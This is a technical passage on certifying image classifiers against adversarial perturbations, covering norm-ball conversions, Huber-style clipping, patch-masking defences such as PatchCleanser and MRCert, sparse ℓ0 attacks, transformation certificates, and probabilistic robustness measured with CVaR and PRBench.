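A method built for the required norm usually gives a stronger guarantee than a result converted from another norm. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz result at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.9/255 with 55.8% certified, while bound propagation certifies 64.4% directly at 2/255. The Lipschitz network is much more accurate on clean images, though, so some users would accept its weaker guarantee.

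On large photographs, converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ can even give better results than certifying ℓ∞ robustness directly. Cohen and colleagues certify 19% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, which guarantees the same accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.3/255, despite the dimension barrier. Bound propagation certifies 14.1% at 1/255 on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The comparison is inexact because the resolutions differ and smoothing's certificates are probabilistic, but it is a reason to try both methods.

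For the watermarking program that rewrites the two lowest bits of every value, the right ball has an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 rows fall short of the 0.65 radius needed to contain this ball, and the ℓ∞ row at 2/255 is also too small. Only the row at 8/255 covers it, with 35.1% certified accuracy. Training and verifying at 3/255 should give a better result than using a benchmark radius. The owner could also restrict the program to the lowest bit, which would reduce the radius to 1/255. The network with 64.4% certified accuracy already covers that radius.

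## Certifying against patches, sparse changes and image transformations

A sticker on a stop sign can change a few pixels by any amount without changing the rest. That change doesn't fit in a small norm ball, but it closely resembles the corruption studied in robust statistics, where a few observations can take any value. We can apply those ideas to a single test image by treating the image as the sample and its patches or pixels as the observations. A certificate for one image only has to bound how much the corrupted parts can change a total, so it works even though neighbouring patches aren't independent.

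### Huber's clipped test

Suppose several observations all come from p or all come from q, and we want to know which. The classical test multiplies their likelihood ratios p(x)/q(x) and chooses p if the product is large enough. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio near zero or infinity can override all the others. He replaced each ratio with

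max(c′, min(c″, p(x)/q(x)))

and proved that, with the right limits c′ and c″, this test is minimax for two kinds of neighbourhood, Huber contamination and total variation.

The limits depend on p, q and η. For Huber contamination, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* gives the condition for the upper limit as

P(H)/c″ − Q(H) = η/(1−η),

where H is the set of observations with a ratio above c″, and P(H) and Q(H) are its probabilities under p and q. If p and q are normal with standard deviation 1 and means 1 and −1, the ratio is e^(2x). For η = 0.05, c″ is about 6.6 and, by symmetry, c′ is about 0.15. An observation of 3 has a ratio of 403 but counts as 6.6.

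With one observation and equal priors, clipping never changes the decision, because c′ < 1 < c″. It can change the decision when the priors are unequal. For example, if q is ten times as likely as p beforehand, choosing p requires a likelihood ratio above 10, and the clipped ratio from a single observation is never that large.

With many observations, it is easier to add the logarithms of the ratios. In this example, each observation then contributes between −1.89 and 1.89, however extreme it is.

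The test can be sensitive to the choice of η. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* constructs cases in which a test designed for slightly less contamination than is present fails completely as the sample grows. If only a range for η is known, the test should use the top of the range. The test is also hard to apply to photographs, because images in a class such as "cat" do not follow a single known distribution. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, extend Huber's test to sets of distributions for each hypothesis. Patch defences use the clipping from Huber's test without modelling the distributions.

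### A picture as sixteen observations

Suppose a classifier divides a picture into 16 patches, computes a number from each one, and adds the numbers up. A number is positive if the patch looks like label A and negative if it looks like B. If every patch gives +0.5, the total is 8. If the numbers are not clipped to a fixed range, an attacker who controls one patch can make it contribute −8, which brings the total to −0.5 and reverses the label.

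If the classifier clips each contribution at ±1, a corrupted patch can lower the total by at most 1.5, from +0.5 to −1. With m corrupted patches, the total is at least 8 − 1.5m. This is 0.5 for five patches and −1 for six, so the label is certified against any change to any five patches.

| Clipping level | Largest loss per corrupted patch | Corrupted patches tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 1 | 7 |
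| ±1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| ±3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| None | Unlimited | 0 |

Clipping at ±0.5 amounts to a majority vote, and tolerating 7 patches out of 16 is close to the median's breakdown point of one half. But tight clipping also discards useful evidence. Suppose four patches show a bird and contribute +4 each, while twelve show background and contribute −0.5 each. The unclipped total is 10, which is correct. Clipping at ±1 changes the total to 4 − 6 = −2, so the classifier gets the image wrong even without an attack.

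### Why overlap reduces the number tolerated

In a real network, each piece of local evidence depends on a *receptive field*, the part of the image that can affect it. A sticker can corrupt the evidence from every field it touches. In the next table, the image is 224 by 224 pixels, the sticker is a square 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the area), and the evidence is +0.5 per field, clipped at ±1.

| Field width | Spacing between fields | Number of fields | Most fields one sticker touches | Fields tolerated |
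|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 56 pixels | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| 56 pixels | 28 pixels | 49 | 16 | 16 |
| 84 pixels | 28 pixels | 36 | 25 | 11 |

Even when receptive fields don't overlap, a sticker can cover a corner where four of them meet, so the first design withstands one sticker but not necessarily two. In the last design, a single sticker can reach more than twice as many fields as the classifier tolerates. In an ordinary deep network, each final feature depends on most of the picture, so a sticker covering 2% of the pixels may corrupt every feature. A certified defence has to keep the fields small or hide parts of the picture from the network.

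### Clipping, partial views and masks

Clipped BagNet (2020) is the method most similar to Huber's test. It uses a network with small receptive fields and clips the evidence from each. PatchGuard (2021) also uses small receptive fields, but it removes a suspicious window of evidence before adding up the rest.

Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing (2020) instead classifies the picture many times, using only one narrow band of columns each time. Each classification counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes wins. If there are 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide and wrapping around at the edge, a sticker 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. As in partition aggregation, a changed vote narrows the lead by at most two, so a lead of more than 100 votes certifies the prediction. Each vote is based on only about 8% of the picture, which lowers accuracy.

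PatchCleanser (2022) hides a small part and shows the network everything else, so it works with any classifier. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, apply it to pictures of 128 by 128 pixels and stickers 20 pixels wide. They use 36 square masks, each 38 pixels wide, on a 6-by-6 grid with steps of 19 pixels. Wherever the sticker is, at least one mask covers it completely. The defence then works as follows:

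1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the majority label and look at each mask that gave a different one. Add every other mask to it in turn. If its label never changes, return that label.
3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the majority label.

An image is certified if the network labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, this check takes 666 predictions.

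To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a sticker to such a picture, and call the mask that hides it M. With M applied, the altered picture is identical to the clean one, so the network returns the true label, with or without a second mask. If all masks give the same label in step 1, that label is therefore the true one. If they give different labels, a mask with a wrong label can't pass step 2, because adding M restores the true label. When the true label is in the minority, M is one of the minority masks and passes step 2. When the true label is in the majority, no minority mask passes, and step 3 returns the true label.

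The network has to recognize a picture with two masks on it, each hiding about 9% of the area, although the sticker covers only 2.4%. Smaller masks must be placed at smaller steps, so there are more of them. Masks 24 pixels wide at steps of 5 pixels would hide about 3.5% each, but the certificate would require 484 masks and 117,370 predictions.

### Certified accuracy against one sticker

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these defences on ImageNet, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds newer ones. All the figures below are for a square sticker covering about 2% of the picture, placed anywhere and with any content.

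| Defence | How it limits the sticker | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | Clips local evidence | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Derandomized smoothing | Vote over narrow bands | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | Removes a window of evidence | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Smoothing with vision transformers, three versions | Vote over partial views | 69.3–71.4% | 38.3–41.4% |
| PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser | Pairs of masks | 81.4% | 53.4% |
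| PatchCleanser | Pairs of masks | 83.9% | 62.1% |

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the same figures for PatchCleanser. The defenses that apply Huber's idea most literally perform worst, partly because their networks use small receptive fields and narrow views, which lower accuracy even on clean images. PatchCleanser can use a large vision transformer and lowers its clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

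Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% for their method, which uses one round of masks and would need much less computation. Their theorems prove that every possible sticker is covered by at least k masks, but not that the voting rule then returns the right label. When the masks disagree, the rule picks a label that appears exactly k times, if there is one, and otherwise the majority label. Suppose there are 30 masks, and six of them hide the sticker. If an attacker makes 23 of the other 24 return the same wrong label and leaves one correct, the true label gets seven votes and the majority rule picks the wrong label. Coverage alone doesn't rule this out, so the 75.5% needs a further proof before it can be compared with the other figures.

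Correct predictions under every single mask prove a weaker guarantee, called *detection*. If a sticker changes the label, the mask that hides it changes the label back, so the system can raise an alarm whenever the prediction under any mask differs from the prediction on the unmasked picture. For detecting stickers of the same size on ImageNet, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% certified accuracy with a vision transformer, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier methods. Detection suits a system that can hand doubtful pictures to a person. It also brings false alarms, and an attacker who only wants to stop the system can use stickers to trigger alarms.

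### When a mask hides the answer

Certified accuracy also depends on where the detail that determines the label is in the picture. On German traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained network certified only 4.8% of pictures, although the network was 99.2% accurate without the defence. Most signs differ only in a small symbol at the centre. With a smaller network, masks at the border caused error rates of about 3%, while the four central masks caused error rates of 50–59%. PatchCleanser with that network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask covers the digits.

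Training the network on pictures covered with pairs of the same masks raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof still applies because it holds for any network. The defended network was 85.7% accurate on pictures with digital stickers, but its worst-case accuracy could be lower because the attack targeted the undefended network.

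These results come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting. If two masks hide both digits of a speed limit and nothing else distinguishes the signs, no network can read the limit reliably, however it is trained, so the certificate has to fail.

### Pictures that arrive already altered

All these certified accuracies were measured on clean test images. A deployed system may receive an image that already carries a sticker, and the system's owner may want a certificate for that image. An ℓ2 certificate transfers easily to this case. If it covers every image within distance r of the one received, and the attacker moved the original by less than r, it also covers the original.

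Zhou and colleagues show that the usual masking certificate can't prove to the user that the returned label is right when it is checked against the label of the picture received. Suppose the original picture has a certificate and a sticker changes the undefended network's label. Masking the sticker restores the original label, which disagrees with the new one, so the check fails. PatchCleanser still returns the right label here, but without proof for the user.

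MRCert uses up to four masks at once and can issue certificates for both clean and altered images. On 500 ImageNet images attacked with 32-pixel patches, the undefended network misclassified every image. MRCert classified 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%, while PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly and certified none. On clean images, MRCert's certified accuracy is 39.5%, against 53.4% for PatchCURE, so PatchCURE, the simpler method, is the better choice for anyone who doesn't need certificates in deployment.

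### Larger, longer and extra stickers

A masking certificate holds only if at least one mask covers the whole sticker wherever it is placed. In the traffic-sign design, a sticker 21 pixels wide can be placed so that every mask leaves part of it visible. A 10-by-40-pixel strip has the same area as the assumed 20-by-20 square but is longer than any mask. A threat model of "a 2% patch" is therefore incomplete without a shape and a maximum width.

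Assuming a larger sticker from the start reduces certified accuracy surprisingly little. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 66.4% for stickers covering 1% of the picture, 62.1% for 2% and 59.0% for 3%.

Certifying against two stickers is much harder than certifying against one. The condition for withstanding two stickers uses sets of four masks instead of pairs, and it is the same as MRCert's condition for certifying a clean picture and all its altered versions. On ImageNet, 38.7% of pictures meet it for 16-pixel stickers and 15.6% for 32-pixel stickers. For two stickers of 48 pixels or more, neither PatchCURE nor the best smoothing method that Zhou and colleagues tested could certify any picture.

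### Scattered pixels

An ℓ0 attacker can scatter changes across the image, which is much harder to defend against than a sticker with the same number of pixels. Changing one pixel in each of the 16 patches above can corrupt all the evidence, while changing 16 pixels in a 4-by-4 square affects at most four patches.

Smoothing by random ablation gives a certificate for this case. The classifier takes a vote over many copies of the picture, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels. Suppose each copy shows 45 of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and the attacker changes five. All five stay hidden with probability

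(739/784) × (738/783) × (737/782) × (736/781) × (735/780) ≈ 0.74.

The attacker can therefore change at most 26% of the votes, so a label with more than 76% of them is safe. With twelve changed pixels, the attacker's share rises above 50%, so even a unanimous vote certifies no more than eleven. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) write in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* that this defence loses its robust guarantees if pixel values can be arbitrarily large. However, the calculation above doesn't depend on any limit on pixel values, because a hidden pixel has no effect whatever its value, so their finding can only concern robustness beyond the certificate.

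Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, worked out what the best possible classifier can achieve in a simple case. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yμ plus Gaussian noise, where μ is a fixed list of d numbers. Without an attacker, the best classifier is linear. Once an attacker may change one value without limit, no linear classifier does better than guessing. (Real pixels lie between 0 and 1, which already acts as a form of clipping.)

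They replace the weighted sum with a truncated one. The classifier multiplies each input value by its weight, sorts the products, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds the rest. This is a trimmed mean in all but name. If an attacker changes at most k values, the truncated sum differs from the clean, untruncated one by at most

8k × the largest product, in absolute value, on the clean input.

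A clean score above this bound therefore certifies the label, but the bound can be loose. For example, 16 products of +0.5 total 8. The bound is 8 × 0.5 = 4 for one changed value and 16 × 0.5 = 8 for two, so it certifies only one. A direct count shows that truncation withstands seven changed values, because it drops the seven corrupted products and seven good ones, leaving two good ones.

How many changed values any classifier can withstand depends on how information about the class is spread across the input. Suppose an input has d values, each with a mean of ±1/√d, where the class sets the sign, and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Without an attacker, the best error rate is 16%. Delgosha and colleagues prove that, as d grows, truncation keeps this error rate if the attacker changes far fewer than √d values, and that no classifier beats guessing if the attacker can change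 far more than √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The attacker uses the same strategy that defeated every estimator of a contaminated mean. Each value follows a slightly different bell curve under each of the two labels, and the attacker changes just enough values to make the curves identical. With d values, the attacker changes each one with probability about 0.8/√d, or about 0.8√d values on average. In a photograph with 150,528 values, changing about 310 of them, or 0.2%, erases all information about the label.

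The positive half of the theorem is much weaker at this size. With d = 150,528, the published upper bound on the error rate is 42% for one changed value, 48% for two and more than 50% for three. The √d threshold describes how robustness scales and is not a certificate for 388 pixels. *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the analysis beyond Gaussian noise.

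Ignoring the most informative value can even make a classifier more robust. In one of their examples, the first value has a mean of d^(−1/3) and all the others have means near d^(−1/2). A classifier that uses the first value withstands on the order of d^(1/3) changes, while one that ignores it withstands d^(1/2), up to small factors. With a million values, that means about 100 changes for the first classifier and 1,000 for the second.

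Beliaev and colleagues put truncation into the first layer of a neural network and combine it with adversarial training. They report large gains on MNIST and CIFAR under strong sparse attacks, but testing particular attacks doesn't certify robustness. One could bound the change in each first-layer value and pass those bounds through the remaining layers, but the factor of 8k would probably make the result very loose.

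### Brightness and blur

Someone who dims or tilts a picture changes nearly every pixel but has only one or two numbers to choose. Let T(x, θ) be the picture x after a transformation with parameter θ, such as an angle. The certificate then states that

f(T(x, θ)) = f(x) for every θ in a stated range.

Brightness is the easiest case. Adding b₁ to every pixel and then b₂ is the same as adding b₁ + b₂, so the defender can smooth over the brightness itself by having the classifier vote on copies of the image with random brightness changes, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The proof for Gaussian noise then applies in one dimension and certifies every brightness change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning class's share of the vote. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.47, almost half the range from black to white. On a photograph with 150,528 values, a change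 of that size has an ℓ2 length of about 180, far beyond any ℓ2 certificate in use.

The proof fails if software clips pixel values at 1. A pixel at 0.9 that is brightened by 0.3 stops at 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. The two changes no longer cancel, so a certificate for unclipped values doesn't cover a saved image with clipped highlights.

Gaussian blurs also combine by addition if we measure each one by its variance, in squared pixels. A blur can't be negative, so the defender needs a different noise distribution. Suppose the variance of the random blur follows an exponential distribution with mean τ. If the attacker first blurs the picture with variance β, the share of votes against the winning label grows by a factor of at most e^(β/τ). The label is safe as long as e^(β/τ)(1 − p) < 1/2, or

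β < τ log[1/(2(1 − p))].

For τ = 10 and p = 0.99, this gives β < 39, which corresponds to a standard deviation of up to about 6 pixels. The certificate holds only if the implemented blurs combine in this way on a grid of pixels, and it does not cover motion blur.

### Rotation and interpolation errors

Rotating an image twice on a pixel grid doesn't give the same result as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles, because a rotated pixel usually lands between grid points and software fills in the new values by averaging neighbours. The same happens with shifts along a row. Shifting the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and another half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two final results differ by 0.61 in ℓ2 for one bright pixel.

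A certificate for rotation has to bound this error. One approach goes as follows:

1. Choose a fine grid of angles across the range.
2. For every angle between two grid points, bound the ℓ2 distance from the rotated picture to the nearest picture on the grid. Call the largest such distance M.
3. Certify each picture on the grid with ordinary Gaussian smoothing.
4. If all of them have the same label and a radius above M, every angle in the range has that label.

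For rotations of up to 30° either way, 10,000 grid angles are 0.006° apart. At an angle halfway between two of them, a pixel 112 pixels from the centre is 0.006 pixels from where either grid angle would put it. If brightness changes by about 0.05 per pixel, as it might in a soft photograph, M is about 0.07. For an artificial picture with the sharpest possible contrast everywhere, M could reach 2. The defender therefore has to compute M for each picture.

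The confidence level also needs care, because a single image now takes 10,000 smoothing certificates. The simplest way to keep their total risk of error below 0.1% is to allow each certificate a risk of one in ten million.

In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) developed transformation-specific smoothing and reported a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° in either direction.

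Bound propagation can certify transformations without sampling. It computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a small range of angles, then passes these intervals through the network. If the range is wide, the intervals are too loose to be useful. In the row above, shifts between zero and one pixel let both the third and the fourth value vary from 0 to 1, so the intervals include a row with no bright pixel. Dividing the range into ten parts narrows each interval to a width of 0.1, but this requires ten verifications for one parameter and a thousand for three.

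### Two transformations at once

Separate certificates for rotation and brightness don't cover an image that is both rotated and dimmed. Suppose the winning margin is 1 − 0.8a − 0.8b, where a and b are the fractions of the permitted rotation and dimming that the attacker uses. Either change alone leaves a margin of at least 0.2, but using both in full lowers it to −0.6.

Smoothing can cover some combinations without a larger grid. Suppose the defender adds random brightness with standard deviation σ_b and pixel noise with standard deviation σ to each rotated picture on the grid. If the attacker rotates the picture and then changes its brightness by b, the label is safe when

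√[(b/σ_b)² + (M/σ)²] < Φ⁻¹(p).

The same method also covers small unmodelled changes. If every picture on the grid has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and M is 0.07, the certificate covers any rotation in the range followed by any further change of ℓ2 length below 0.43, a limit far too small to include a sticker.

Like a norm ball, a range of parameters can include pictures whose true label has changed, such as a 6 turned by 180° into a 9. The proof covers only the pictures that a particular resampling formula produces. When the camera tilts, the sensor records the scene again, with different averaging, noise and edges. A certificate for software rotation therefore covers a tilted camera only if the remaining difference between the camera's picture and the software-rotated one fits within the spare ℓ2 radius.

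## When an average-case or probabilistic guarantee is enough

A camera records fresh noise with every picture, and nobody chooses that noise to fool the classifier. A guarantee for most perturbations, rather than all of them, may then be enough. People call several different claims "average-case", and each needs its own formula and test.

### Two claims about random perturbations

Let δ be a random perturbation from a stated distribution, such as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input value. *Random-corruption accuracy* averages over pictures and perturbations together:

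P over (x, y) and δ of [ f(x + δ) = y ].

*Probabilistic robustness* keeps one picture fixed and averages only over the perturbations:

p(x) = P over δ of [ f(x + δ) = y ].

The claim is that p(x) ≥ 1 − ρ for a small tolerance ρ. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) reports the fraction of test images that meet this condition. This measure resembles certified accuracy, but it covers all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations instead of all of them.

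Two classifiers with 99% accuracy under random corruption can have very different probabilistic robustness. Suppose the first misclassifies each picture under 1% of perturbations, while the second misclassifies 1% of pictures under every perturbation and the rest under none. With a tolerance of ρ = 0.1%, none of the pictures pass for the first classifier and 99% pass for the second.

If the failure rate averaged over all pictures is m, at most a fraction m/ρ of the pictures can have a failure rate above ρ. For example, an average rate of 0.05% means that at most 5% of pictures fail on more than 1% of perturbations.

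### Losses between the mean and the maximum

Training needs a loss that changes smoothly, and researchers have proposed several that lie between the average loss over perturbations and the worst-case loss. L denotes the loss at x + δ, which is random because δ is random.

- The L^q norm is (E[L^q])^(1/q). Rice, Bair, Zhang and Kolter proposed it for this purpose in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021).
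- The log-sum-exp loss is (1/t) log E[e^(tL)].
- The quantile loss is the smallest u that L exceeds with probability at most ρ. Robey and colleagues build their definition of robustness on it.
- The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of L over the worst share ρ of perturbations. It equals the minimum over α of α + E[max(L − α, 0)]/ρ.

Suppose the loss is 10 on 1% of the perturbations and 0 on the others. The mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 10.

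| Loss | Lenient setting | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| L^q norm | 0.1 (q = 1) | 6.3 (q = 10) | 9.5 (q = 100) |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.17 (t = 0.1) | 5.4 (t = 1) | 9.5 (t = 10) |
| Quantile | 0 (ρ = 5%) | 0 (ρ = 2%) | 10 (ρ = 0.5%) |
| CVaR | 2 (ρ = 5%) | 5 (ρ = 2%) | 10 (ρ = 0.5%) |

Robey and colleagues object that q and t have no clear link to any statement about robustness, whereas ρ is the share of perturbations on which the classifier may fail. Failures rarer than ρ do not affect the quantile, but they do affect CVaR, which is never smaller than the quantile.

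A low CVaR also bounds the probability of a wrong label. When the network returns a wrong label, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. If CVaR at level ρ is below this value, less than a fraction ρ of the perturbations can produce a wrong label.

The L^q norm is hard to estimate when q is large. If the loss is 10 on one perturbation in a million and 0 elsewhere, the L^100 norm is 8.7, but a thousand random draws will almost certainly give an estimate of 0. Rice and colleagues used a sampling method that seeks out high losses, but this makes training slower.

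### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Suppose random perturbations of one picture produce a wrong label with unknown probability u. The chance that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for u gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

u ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 draws produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million requires about three million draws without a failure, which would take about 55 minutes per photograph on the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used for ImageNet in 2019.

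A few failures loosen the bound but don't invalidate it. With 3,000 draws, the bound is 0.16% after one failure, 0.26% after three and 0.57% after ten. The tester has to fix the number of draws in advance, because someone who restarts after every failure will eventually get a run without failures from almost any classifier.

The 95% confidence applies to one picture. For the bounds on all 10,000 pictures in a test set to hold at once with 95% confidence, each picture needs about 12,200 draws without a failure instead of 3,000. Testing random-corruption accuracy takes less computation because one draw per picture is enough. But the tester needs many different pictures, since even a thousand draws on each of ten pictures provide little information about other pictures.

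Webb and colleagues (2019) proposed a splitting method for very rare failures. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as breaking the estimate into several easier ones. For example, a probability of one in a million can be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The draws in later steps usually depend on earlier ones, so the simple bound above no longer applies and the result is only an estimate.

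Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, avoid sampling altogether. They start from the linear lower bounds that worst-case verifiers compute, and work out how often such a bound is positive under the noise. In the small network used earlier to illustrate bound propagation, linear relaxation showed that the score is at least 0.5 − x₁ within an ℓ∞ radius of 1. This can be as low as −0.5, so there was no worst-case certificate. If x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, however, the bound is positive for 75% of draws, which proves that the label holds for at least 75% of the noise. (The true figure is 100%.)

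The method gains more when there are many inputs, because independent perturbations partly cancel in the weighted sum. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, Weng and colleagues certified radii up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case method did for small networks and up to 32.8% larger for large ones, with a guarantee for 99.99% of the noise. The 99.99% is a share of perturbations, although they call it a confidence level, and the bound involves no sampling error. The gain is limited partly because the linear bound must hold throughout the ball and gets looser as the ball grows.

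### Why rare failures are compatible with easy attacks

A low failure rate under noise doesn't mean that the nearest error is far away. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out the relation for a flat decision boundary. Let D be the distance from the picture to the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ however many inputs there are. The failure rate is therefore μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives

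D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√d, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Making failures much rarer hardly changes this:

| Failure rate at σ = 0.1 | Draws without failure needed to show it | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance, photograph |
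|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.31 | 126 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.48 | 82 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 0.60 | 65 |

A classifier can therefore be correct under all but one in a million random noise vectors of length 39 and still fail under a change of length 0.48 aimed straight at the decision boundary.

Randomized smoothing uses the same formula to certify a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. For a single prediction by the underlying network, the formula gives the distance to the nearest error only if the decision boundary is flat.

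Real boundaries are not exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary prediction holds. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors somewhat farther away than predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception, because it had become more robust to small attacks without improving under noise.

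Individual pictures can also deviate from the predicted distance. One ImageNet network labelled a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08, which predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, and an attack aimed at any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

Part of the link holds even if the boundary of the error region is not flat. If a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies fail, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a *noisy copy* to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). No similar bound holds for the distance from the clean picture. For example, suppose a classifier fails only when the noise is longer than 38.96. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies of the photograph fail, yet the nearest error is 38.96 from the clean picture.

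Accuracy under noise is still a useful check on a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### The case for tolerating a few failures

Requiring robustness to every perturbation can cost accuracy that robustness to nearly every perturbation does not. Robey and colleagues prove this for two normally distributed classes and perturbations drawn evenly from an ℓ2 ball. Take the earlier example with class means at distance 2 from the boundary, and spread it over 150,528 inputs. At a radius of 0.5:

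| Requirement | How far a picture must be from the boundary | Best error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without perturbation | 0 | 2.28% |
| Correct for 99% of perturbations | 0.003 | 2.29% |
| Correct for all but one in a million | 0.006 | 2.31% |
| Correct for all | 0.5 | 6.68% |

As the number of inputs grows, the extra error from the probabilistic requirement goes to zero for any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0. However, the requirement is weak, so a picture 0.006 from the boundary passes the third test even though an attacker can change its label using only 1% of the permitted radius.

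Robey and colleagues also construct learning problems that need far fewer training examples when the tolerance is above zero than when it is zero. These constructions prove that such problems exist, but they don't show that classifying photographs is one of them.

A worst-case certificate may also fail to cover ordinary sensor noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 moves a typical pixel value by two or three steps on an 8-bit scale. On a photograph with 150,528 values, its ℓ2 norm is about 3.9 and its largest single change is roughly 11/255. This noise falls outside every ImageNet norm ball certified in the results quoted so far, so a probabilistic guarantee for it covers inputs that those certificates do not.

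The other argument for a probabilistic guarantee is that checking it takes less compute. Sampling works on any network without access to its weights, and it requires a predictable number of queries. Whether training for probabilistic robustness also takes less compute depends on the method.

### Does training need a new method?

Robey and colleagues train with CVaR. For each training picture the algorithm draws several random perturbations, finds the cut-off that separates the highest losses from the rest, and updates the network using only the losses above it. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value, they reported:

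| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct on at least 99% of noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| L^q norm of Rice and colleagues | 85.1% | 74.8% | 3.2% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

CVaR training kept nearly all the ordinary accuracy and beat the best adversarially trained network by almost six points on the probabilistic measure, but it offered no protection against the attack.

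*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven data sets and concluded that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose. It cautiously suggests that such specialized methods may have little practical use.

Much of the disagreement comes from the denominator. Zhang and colleagues count only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise, arguing that a stable mistake isn't robustness. That is true, but Robey and colleagues' definition already compares each prediction with the true label, so a stable mistake scores zero. Multiplying the *PRBench* figures by clean accuracy gives the share of all pictures. The table shows both for a CIFAR-10 network and uniform noise of up to 0.03, or about 8/255:

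| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct on 99% of noise, share of correct pictures | Same, share of all pictures | Under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| One random perturbation per picture | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% | 30 |
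| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 44.8% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 44.0% | 160 |

KL-PGD searches for perturbations that change the predicted probabilities most, while AT-PR searches for the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors and trains on that error.

The simplest method, which adds one random perturbation to each training picture, is also the best when measured by the share of all pictures. PGD training scores 82.2%, almost exactly the 82.3% that Robey and colleagues found, but CVaR training scores 83.2% against their 88.6%. CVaR training also took twice as long as PGD training here, although Robey and colleagues present it as needing considerably less computation.

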